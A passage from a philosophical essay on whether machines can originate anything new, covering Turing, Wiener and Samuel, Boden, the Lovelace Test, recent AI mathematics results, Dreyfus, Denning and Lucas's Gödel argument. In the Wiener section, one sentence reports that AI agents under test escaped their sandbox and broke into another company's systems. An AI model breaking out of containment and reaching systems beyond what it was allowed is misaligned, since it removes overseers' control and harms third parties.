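| four | 1.875 | −1.875 | −0.625 |

The author wrote one line and chose none of these columns. She did choose the starting point and the half-way step, which together keep the weight between −2 and 2 as long as the targets stay in that range. So she put in a way of responding to targets and some limits on the result, but whoever supplies the targets determines whether the weight ends up near 2 or near −2.

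The program then multiplies any number it receives by its weight. It turns 10 into 17.5 after three targets of 2, and into −17.5 after three targets of −2. Nobody typed 17.5, and perhaps nobody thought of it.

Turing proposed to build a thinking machine by dividing the work in this way. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people might write the program for an adult mind in fifty years, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He preferred to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He imagined the child's brain as like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He had already taught one small machine a few things this way, though he admitted that his methods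 were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

He pointed out that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so he found it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Engineers now train large language models in broadly the same way, with a more elaborate rule and billions of weights. They can print out every weight, but reading the weights does not let them predict what the model will write next.

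### Crediting the people who supplied the data

A critic can credit the people who supplied the data instead of the programmer. The programmer did not choose 1.75, but whoever kept typing 2 more or less did. This reply is mostly right for the one-weight learner, because its weight only moves towards what somebody entered. The reply is less convincing for 17.5, which followed from the data although nobody supplied it. Crediting the typist with 17.5 again assumes that whoever supplies the premises supplies everything that follows from them.

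The reply is also less convincing if it applies equally to people. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A physicist learns from teachers, textbooks and colleagues. If supplying someone's material were enough to deserve the credit for what they make of it, the credit for her discoveries would go to her teachers, then to their teachers, and so on back to people who had no teachers and whose brains were produced by evolution. Nobody would ever have originated anything, and most people would reject the principle rather than accept that conclusion.

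Turing did not think originality was common among people either. He compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, an incoming neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough one it sets off a growing chain reaction. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, and that an idea entering them produces on average less than one idea in reply. Only a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He admitted that this did not show that a machine could do the same, but it is a useful reminder to compare machines with ordinary people as well as with people like Newton.

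Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a counterexample to the claim that people find things out for themselves while machines only process what people give them. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some expert commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand, and it went on to win the game. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that AlphaGo had rated as about equally unlikely, and people credited that move to him rather than to his teachers.

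DeepMind had trained AlphaGo partly on records of human games, so a critic could still give the people who played them some credit for the move. But AlphaGo chose it even though its model of human play rated it very unlikely. In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random moves, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. People supplied the rules, the goal of winning and the method of learning, but a critic could not credit human players with its strategies.

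A language model obviously depends a great deal on the people who wrote its training text, and none of this settles exactly how much. But the claim that "it only gives back what people gave it" is about particular systems, so we have to check it for each one.

### Wiener and Samuel

Two people who knew the early learning programs well drew opposite conclusions from them. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers. It scored positions using a weighted set of factors, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing to review earlier games and work out which weights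 would best have separated the wins from the losses. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly beat the person who wrote it.

He concluded that these programs showed originality, even in the weights behind their strategy. But he admitted that the list of factors was rigid, and that the programs were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy at every stage.

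Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he repeats the belief that Wiener had attacked, that unless a machine malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says the intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

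Samuel knew that his program could outplay him, so the two men agreed on the facts but disagreed about what counts as putting something into a machine. Samuel counted anything a machine derives by rules that somebody gave it. In that sense his claim is true of any program that works properly, whatever its output, so it gives us no reason to expect the output to be dull or safe.

Wiener was mainly worried about control. He granted that we may always be able to understand our machines, but thought we might do so too late. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, his unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him. Samuel could say that the factory followed the owner's intention, and Wiener could agree, because the owner would be bankrupt either way. Real AI agents have since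 acted against their makers' intentions. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions that OpenAI agents under test in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and broke into another company's systems.

Samuel stated the argument's assumptions more openly than most of its defenders. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that our actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". So he saw that his reasoning would apply to people if they were mechanical, and he avoided this result by assuming that they are not. A reader who thinks that brains are mechanical therefore has no reason to accept his contrast between people and machines. Samuel also assumed that a mechanical being cannot have a real will, which compatibilists deny.

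### New to its maker and new in history

The phrase "really new" is also ambiguous. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished psychological creativity, which is having an idea that is new to oneself, from historical creativity, which is having an idea that no one has had before. A child who works out for herself that she can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them into fifty sums of 101 has an idea that is new to her, though mathematicians have known it for centuries. Patent offices and journals care about historical novelty, but the child's case is just as interesting to someone who wants to know how minds work, because other people's earlier ideas make no difference to what happened in her head.

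If the objection means that machines never produce anything new in history, it is false, because any computer can multiply two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The product is new but worthless, which is why Boden also required a creative idea to be valuable. The objection is worth discussing if it means that machines never produce anything both new in history and valuable, a claim people can test.

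If the objection is about psychological creativity, it is harder to test. Boden meant that, in some sense, the maker of an idea could not have had it before, because the maker's old ways of thinking did not allow it. A critic will say that a program's rules allow everything it ever prints, but a brain's chemistry likewise allows everything its owner thinks. We can say that the child could not have had her idea earlier only if we describe her habits and methods and ignore what her neurons could have done. If we describe a learning program in the same way, by the methods it has acquired so far, some of its later outputs will also be beyond those methods.

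Boden treated all this as separate from the question of whether a computer could really be creative or only perform as if it were. She thought no performance would settle that question, and that the answer was partly a moral decision about how much respect to give such a machine.

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test. They thought that programs could pass Turing's imitation game with cheap tricks, and they wanted a test that only a machine that originated something could pass. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if:

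- it produces some output, such as a story;
- the output is not a hardware fluke, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it;
- its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. It failed the test, however good its stories were, because its builders could explain where every part of each story came from.

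The test depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the program's steps is enough, no ordinary program can pass, because its designer can always make such a record. The test would then rule out machine originality by definition. If an explanation must be something a person can follow, large neural networks pass too easily, because nobody can say in manageable terms why billions of weights produced a particular sentence, even a worthless one.

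On that reading, the test measures how much the designer understands, which can change while the machine stays the same. If researchers found a good way next year to explain how networks work, a machine that passes the test today would fail it, although its output would be no less original. We don't treat people this way. Mozart would still have composed the *Jupiter* symphony even if neuroscientists could one day explain exactly how his brain produced it.

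### Mathematical problems that nobody had solved

Lovelace said that the Engine could not anticipate analytical truths, so mathematics is a fair place to test the claim that machines originate nothing. It is also useful because, when nobody knows the solution to a problem, nobody can have put it into the program or the training data, except in the sense that Euclid put the nine-point circle into his geometry by stating axioms that imply it.

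In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of points on a plane. Mathematicians had worked on the question for nearly 80 years when OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about it. But AI companies disclosed little about how they got such results or how often they had tried and failed.

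Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore ran a test with fixed rules, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult from the 652 then unsolved. Five models each tried every problem once, and Epoch stopped any attempt that reached $300 or 72 hours. An attempt succeeded only if the model wrote a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

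OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It found a counterexample to one conjecture after 15 hours, for $218, and proved another after 16 hours, for $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and different set-ups. Counting these, Astra solved five problems at least once, and the computing cost over $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but proved another in only one of three.

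The models had no internet access, but they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Nobody had a proof of any of the 68 problems when Epoch set up the test. So Astra relied on a vast amount of human mathematics, as any mathematician does, and used it to reach results that no human had reached. Bloom had chosen only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. By that standard, the results are valuable as well as new in history.

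Two out of 68 is a low score, and Epoch called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". The low score is relevant to how soon machines will replace mathematicians, but it does not support an impossibility argument, which a single genuine case refutes. A critic could still say that people chose the problems and Astra only answered them, which is true of this test but also of most doctoral students.

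### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published far more mathematics with much less checking. It released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the recommendations of an independent advisory group when deciding how to release them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and, citing Scientific American, that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

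Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another fourteen. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

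In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

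In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought that the code probably contained a valid solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have come up with two different proofs. If OpenAI's programmers had put the proof into the models, the company would probably know whether there were two.

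The release is therefore weaker evidence about any one result than Epoch's test is, and it is little guide to how often the model succeeds. But it would be surprising if none of the results were correct. By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 of Epoch's 68 problems. Many of those solutions came from this release, and Epoch links to OpenAI's Lean proofs and papers for them.

Some of the questions may not have come from people either. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain problems, because these were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this, so it remains a guess.

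### A dispute over credit

The people who supplied the material may sometimes have a strong claim. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports.

Whether their complaint is justified depends on what OpenAI had seen of their work and how much its model added. We would ask the same questions if they accused a human rival of reading their notes. The complaint has nothing to do with who wrote the training program, although the original argument would give that person all the credit.

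## Whether skill without explicit rules is beyond a machine that follows rules

It is hard to write program instructions for a skill that nobody can describe. Most people can recognise a friend in a crowd without being able to say how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and said that we know more than we can tell. If machines can only follow explicit rules, tacit skills seem to be beyond them.

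### Turing's version of the argument

Turing discussed this in 1950 as the argument from "informality of behaviour". His example was a driver's rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, which doesn't cover a fault that makes both lights appear together. The driver may decide it is safest to stop, but stopping may cause another problem later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

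Some people then conclude that we are not machines. Turing set out their reasoning roughly like this:

1. If people had a complete set of rules to live by, they would be machines.
2. People have no such rules.
3. So people are not machines.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. The argument has the same form as this one: if Rex were a cat, he would be an animal; he is not a cat; therefore he is not an animal. That conclusion is false if Rex is a dog. Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, though most logicians would now call it denying the antecedent. He doubted that anyone ever stated the argument quite so plainly, but he believed that people relied on it.

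The argument becomes valid if we reverse premise 1 to read "all machines have a complete set of rules". Whether the premises are true then depends on what "rules" means. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can be conscious of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body. He gave "stop if you see red lights" as an example of a rule of conduct and "if you pinch him he will squeak" as an example of a law of behaviour.

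| What "rules" means | "All machines have a complete set" | "People have no complete set" |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | doubtful | very plausible |
| Laws of behaviour | true | unknown |

Turing focused on the laws of behaviour. He used his unpredictable program on the Manchester computer to argue that such laws may exist even though we have not found them.

A program's instructions resemble what Turing called rules of conduct, because the machine acts on them, but they need not be rules about the task it performs. Turing's sample instruction is to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302. A computer might carry out millions of such instructions while steering a car through a junction, and none of them would be a rule about traffic lights. The argument therefore depends on the hidden assumption that a machine which follows rules for handling numbers must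 hold its skill as rules about the task.

The founders of AI research nearly made the same assumption. In their proposal for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, they conjectured that every aspect of intelligence has, in principle, a description exact enough for a machine to simulate it. Anyone who took this to mean that people had to supply the description would expect tacit skills to be hard to simulate.

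### Dreyfus's four assumptions

Hubert Dreyfus gave the fullest version of the argument. He drew on phenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies experience as we live it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attributed four assumptions to AI researchers:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works, at some level, by on-off operations like those of a digital computer.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to separate pieces of information.
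- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, whether or not people use those rules.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that make sense independently of one another, so that someone could enter them into a machine one at a time.

Dreyfus rejected all four assumptions. The epistemological assumption matters most here, because a machine could use rules to reproduce our behaviour even if we use none. Astronomers, for example, use equations to predict where planets will be, although the planets do not solve equations. Dreyfus accepted that physical laws govern our bodies too. But he thought that simulating a person from those laws would take an impossible amount of calculation, and that no set of rules would work at the level of what people perceive and do.

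Refuting the four assumptions would show only that researchers had no good reason to expect success, not that machines must fail. Dreyfus therefore also needed to say what people have that a computer can't get.

### Why Dreyfus thought intelligence needs a body

Dreyfus's answer begins with perception. A hazy layer on an apple looks like moisture if we think the apple is fresh, and like dust if we think it is wax. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, and must realise it is milk before noticing whether it is fresh or sour. We also see a house as having a back when only the front is in view. In each case our sense of the whole affects how we perceive the details. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to work from the details to the whole, because it must take up every bit of information explicitly or not at all.

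He argued that these anticipations depend on having a body that can move and handle things. He claimed that a computer programmed by the methods of the time could not reproduce such a body, even if it had wheels and mechanical arms.

In 1980 Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people acquire a skill in stages, from beginner to expert. Beginners follow rules that ignore the particular situation, while experts respond to familiar situations without following rules. According to a column by Peter Denning and B. Scot Rousse in Communications of the ACM, the brothers concluded that machines cannot attain experts' skills because experts don't rely on rules and machines have no biological bodies.

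Much of this describes well what having a skill is like, but it was a poor guide to what machines would do. Dreyfus quoted a report that existing machines could recognise only between 20 and 100 sound patterns. He noted that people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, and he thought further progress towards a dictation machine was unlikely. Phones now take dictation, using the surrounding words to help identify ambiguous sounds.

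According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Dreyfus also claimed that computers could never drive cars, because nobody could lay out the necessary skills as explicit instructions. That prediction was wrong, because Waymo's cars have carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020. The cars operate in areas that the company has mapped in detail, and remote staff can advise them, so they do not yet match a driver who can cope anywhere.

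### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers. His memo is often insulting, but it identifies two mistakes that still turn up in these arguments.

Papert described the "superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of crediting people with powers that nobody has. Dreyfus had pointed out that someone betting on a horse race might need to know that a horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. He argued that a machine cannot check infinitely many such factors, and that if it leaves some out it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that people also leave factors out, and so sometimes do worse than other people.

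The unthinkable fallacy is to declare a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. Dreyfus argued that each word in a sentence helps to fix the context, and the context helps to fix each word, so a machine would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied that the same could be said of the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but solving the equations together gives x = 100 and y = 1.

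Dreyfus discussed the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the small lines at their ends. He said that a machine that scanned the figure point by point would perceive the lines as equal. Papert reported that some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one.

Papert came close to naming the hidden assumption when he wrote that the phenomenologists' criticisms would matter to robotics only if computers had to conform to crude models of behaviour, which they don't. He imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks while we watch and try to work out its criterion. We would find approximate descriptions but might never find the exact one. An observer who did not know what was inside might exclaim that "computers cannot be simulated by programs". The instructions inside would look like "MOVEM FOO BAR",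 not like a rule about the edges of cubes.

This example doesn't fully support Papert's argument, because people who write a program for recognising blocks usually work out rules about edges first and then translate them into instructions. Papert also admitted that he couldn't point to a program that recognised family resemblances, which Dreyfus considered a uniquely human ability. Dreyfus was right to doubt the field's timetable. He quoted the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which did not happen.

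### A network that recognises faces

Programs that learn from examples are a clearer case, because their programmers don't need rules about the task. FaceNet, which Google researchers described in 2015, is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or 0 if the total is negative. For example, a unit with weights 1.5, −0.4 and 0.8 that receives the brightness values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 calculates 0.3 − 0.36 + 0.4 and passes on 0.34.

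After a great many such steps, FaceNet has turned a photograph into a list of 128 numbers. To compare two photographs, it takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, squares these differences and adds them up. Here are some invented lists, shortened to three numbers:

| Photograph | List | Distance from Ann's first photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, first | 0.6, 0, 0.8 | 0 |
| Ann, second | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | 0.08 |
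| Ben | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.72 |

If the program treats any distance below 0.5 as a match, it gets all of these right.

FaceNet learned to recognize faces without being told what to measure. During training, it received photographs in threes, two of one person and one of somebody else. If it did not place the two matching photographs closer together than the mismatched ones by a set margin, the training program adjusted its weights slightly to correct this. On a standard collection of photographs, FaceNet correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person for 99.63% of pairs.

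A clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of FaceNet's arithmetic without coming across a rule such as "if the nose is long, it is Ann". If engineers trained the same network on photographs of dogs, the clerk would tell dogs apart by following the same instructions with different weights.

In one sense FaceNet does have a complete rule about faces, since its instructions and weights together determine which photographs count as Ann's. But this rule is more like one of Turing's laws of behaviour, and the machine can have it even if we cannot put it into words. Kurt Fenstermacher argued more generally, in a 2005 abstract reproduced in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, that people's inability to explain what they know does not imply that nothing can represent it formally.

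### Denning and the Cyc project

People still make this argument despite the success of such programs. Denning, a computer scientist best known for his work on virtual memory, defends a recent version in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). The mistake in his title is the belief that intelligence can exist without a body and can therefore emerge in software.

This is a little unfair to Turing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2011) points out that in 1948 Turing called building an embodied machine a "sure" way to produce a thinking one, and rejected it only because it was impractical at the time. Two years later Turing suggested giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English. He thought people should try both this approach and one that started with abstract activities like chess.

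The publisher's announcement of Denning's book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he says "elude machine learning":

- common sense;
- our daily interactions with other people and our environment;
- feelings and perceptions;
- performance skills, such as playing the violin;
- social and historical culture.

Denning thinks that what he calls the representation problem keeps machines from acquiring any of these. His argument is roughly this:

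1. A computer can work only with data and instructions encoded in a physical form that it can process.
2. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, and we have no idea what to measure in our bodies to reveal it.
3. So computers cannot have our tacit knowledge.

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't require a person to do the encoding. The evidence for premise 2 shows at most that people don't know how to write tacit knowledge down. FaceNet's weights physically encode a way of telling faces apart, and training produced them without anyone explaining how to tell faces apart. Denning expects neural networks to create a "machine tacit knowledge" that humans cannot understand, so he accepts that a machine can know things nobody has put into words. To keep his conclusion, he would need a separate reason why machines cannot acquire the same abilities we have.

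Denning also relies on Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in a form computers could use. Cyc created the first large database of common-sense knowledge, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), and work on it continues. After 40 years it had accumulated 25 million entries. Denning says that even these did not provide enough common sense to make real experts out of expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules collected from specialists. He concludes that much of what experts know "cannot be articulated as propositions".

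Cyc is good evidence that writing common sense down by hand is slow and perhaps hopeless, but weaker evidence that people cannot state the knowledge. Denning and Rousse note in their column that when somebody points out a hidden piece of background, we often say "that's obvious". People can evidently put much of it into words once they notice it. The trouble may be that it is endless and nobody knows beforehand which piece will matter. Either way, Cyc shows little about machines that don't need people to write the entries.

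### What machines learn without being told

Common sense is the easiest of Denning's five kinds to test. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed questions like this one: if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, what is too big? Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, and choosing correctly seems to require some idea of how things fit into containers. By 2019, language models trained on ordinary text, with some extra training on such questions, were answering over 90% correctly without anyone having to enter facts about suitcases. Programs can sometimes exploit accidental patterns in the questions' wording, so a high score does not prove that a model has broad common sense.

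Denning and Rousse think it unlikely that language models can learn tacit knowledge from text, because people are generally unaware of this knowledge and can't write about it. But writing can show knowledge that it does not describe. Few English speakers could explain why "a lovely little old house" sounds right and "an old little lovely house" sounds wrong, but they put adjectives in the usual order when they write, and a program trained on their writing learns to do the same. Some tacit knowledge may leave no trace in text, but machines can also learn from pictures, recordings and movements.

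Denning stresses the importance of context in dealing with other people, because it tells us whether someone is being sarcastic or sincere. He writes that every context rests on previous conversations, which rest on earlier ones, in a pattern that is "endless and fractal". That may be true, but no human follows the pattern to its end, so Papert would have recognised this as another appeal to a superhuman human.

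Denning and Rousse grant that some language models converse well enough to pass the Turing test. In an experiment Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program and then said which was the person. When the researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a suitable persona, judges chose it as the person 73% of the time. A friendship demands much more than five minutes of conversation, and Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) maintains that such fluency leaves out something profound.

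Denning groups feelings with perceptions, but the two need separate treatment. Machines have learned to perceive, at least in the sense of telling faces, voices and words apart. A column reposted in Eponymous Pickle's *ai and tacit knowledge* (2021) observes that babies show these abilities long before they can reason like experts, whereas AI systems could reason long before they could perceive. Their perception caught up only when the internet supplied plenty of labelled examples.

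Denning's example of the violinist shifts from an ability to a feeling. He first says that a virtuoso cannot tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music, and then that a robot imitating skilled players could not grasp how the musician feels. Feeling is an inner state, so no performance will settle whether a machine has it. Even if Denning is right about the feeling, the robot might still play well.

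Culture may be the hardest case. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom Lowney discusses alongside Dreyfus, held that the irreducible part of tacit knowledge is the part that belongs to a community. Customs and slang keep changing, and members of a community keep up by taking part in it. A language model whose training ended last year has not learned this year's changes. This is a limit on such a model, but it arises because the model stopped learning, and a machine could keep learning among people.

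### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up well, and neural networks gave him some support. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and Stuart Dreyfus treated networks as a serious alternative to rule-based programs. A network could acquire a skill even if nobody had a theory of the task, and they had been saying much the same about people.

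The brothers also raised a new objection. Any set of examples leaves open how to treat new cases, and we will call a network intelligent only if it generalises roughly as we do. They thought this might require the network to share our needs, desires and emotions, and to have a body like ours.

Some networks do generalise very strangely. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that adding a faint pattern, invisible to people, to a photograph of a panda could make a network over 99% confident that the photograph showed a gibbon. Language models have no bodies, but they often extend an example as a person would, perhaps because they learn from what people with bodies have written. So a humanlike body is apparently not necessary for everything the brothers had in mind, though it may be for some of it.

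Their new objection does not depend on the hidden assumption about rules. It also does not show that skill is impossible for computers in general, because a computer can control a body.

### Robots and physical skill

Dreyfus asked in 1972 whether abstract reasoning might depend on bodily skills, so that a machine without those skills could not reason abstractly. Programs that have proved new theorems without handling any objects are evidence that it need not, although they learned from people who have bodies. Simon had predicted this order of events, expecting engineers to automate a flexible "central nervous system" long before comparably flexible senses, hands and legs.

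Machines have nevertheless acquired some physical skills that nobody wrote down. Papert mocked the claim that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, and replied that this was a routine question for engineers. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm, trained largely in simulation, had played table tennis against 29 people. It beat all the beginners and won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, but lost every match against advanced players. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich described a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

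Denning says that we do not know how to encode the know-how for skilled performance. If he means that we can't write it out as instructions, he is largely right. But the trained weights of a neural network do encode a skill, and engineers can copy them into another network of the same design.

Table tennis and drone racing have fixed rules, and machines can practise them millions of times in simulation. Housework is in some ways harder, because every kitchen is different. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes not included in their training, though they did not always succeed.

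Language models can learn from trillions of written words, but nobody has a comparable record of how people move their hands when they wash dishes. If this shortage explains why robots have lagged behind programs that write, robots should get better at such tasks as engineers collect more data. Their progress should stall, however much data engineers collect, if these skills require a living body.

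## Gödel's theorem, and the assumption that a computer is a consistent formal system

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. Thirty years later J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued that people can see the truth of some statements that a machine can never prove, so no machine can match a mind. Lucas's critics accept Gödel's theorem but dispute the other assumptions he needs to reach a conclusion about minds.

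### What Gödel proved

Let F be a formal system that includes the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, for counting, adding and multiplying. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true arithmetical sentence that F cannot prove. This sentence, called G(F), means in effect "F cannot prove this sentence".

Gödel gave every formula a number so that a sentence about numbers could also refer to proofs, and even to itself. For example, if the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 3, the codes for the formula 0 = 0 are 1, 3, 1. We can pack these into one number by using them as powers of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Factorising 270 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a number too. Since checking a proof is mechanical, "p is the number of a proof of formula n" is an arithmetical statement about p and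 n, which F can express.

To make the sentence refer to itself, Gödel wrote a formula with a blank in it. It means roughly "F cannot prove the sentence you get by taking formula number ___ and writing that number in its blank." He then filled the blank with the formula's own number. The resulting sentence describes how to build a sentence, and following that description produces the same sentence.

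The proof that F cannot prove G(F) is short:

1. Suppose F proves G(F). Then this proof has a number, p.
2. F can check particular proofs, so F also proves that p is the number of a proof of G(F).
3. But G(F) says that there is no such number, so F has proved the negation of G(F) as well.
4. So F is inconsistent. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is true because that is exactly what it says.

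The theorem requires F to be consistent. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent F proves G(F), and G(F) is then false.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of rules and starting assumptions, so we can write them down as a formal system F. Whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of F.
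2. A machine that models a mind must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. So, by Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
6. The same argument works against any other machine.

An obvious response is to add G(F) to the machine's axioms. Lucas replied that this produces a different machine, which has a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that automatically adds such sentences without end has a Gödel sentence that it never adds.

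Turing objected in 1950 that someone who beats a machine in this way scores only a "petty triumph" over that one machine, since other machines could answer the question. Lucas replied that the issue is whether a mind is the same as some particular machine, not which is superior. He was right about this, because if a person really can do one thing that a machine cannot, however trivial, she is not that machine.

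To get from Gödel's theorem to his conclusion, Lucas needs five premises:

- Everything the machine asserts is a theorem of one fixed system F.
- F is consistent.
- The person can find out which system F is.
- The person knows that F is consistent.
- The machine cannot reach the person's conclusion about G(F).

Lucas defended some of these assumptions openly and at length. Most logicians still think his argument fails, though they disagree about where. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) took their disagreement as a sign that he was not entirely wrong. But an argument with several doubtful premises would also draw such varied criticism.

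### What the machine can prove about itself

The machine can get further with G(F) than Lucas's summary suggests. The proof that a consistent F cannot prove G(F) uses only simple reasoning about numbers, which F can carry out. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could derive G(F), which no consistent F can do. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

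Someone who has only followed Gödel's reasoning therefore has no advantage over the machine. Both can prove that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but neither can conclude that G(F) is true until somebody establishes that F is consistent.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. *Satan stultified* (Lucas 2003, first published in 1968) sets out the step that Putnam rejected, which goes from "I can see that if F is consistent, G(F) is true" to "if F is consistent, I can see that G(F) is true". The second statement does not follow from the first. Similarly, anyone can see that if the lottery ticket in a sealed envelope has won the jackpot, its owner is rich. It doesn't follow that if the ticket has won, anyone can see that its owner is rich, because nobody has opened the envelope.

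Lucas replied that someone who grants that F is consistent can follow the argument and see that G(F) is true. But a machine given the same assumption can also derive G(F).

### Adding consistency as an axiom

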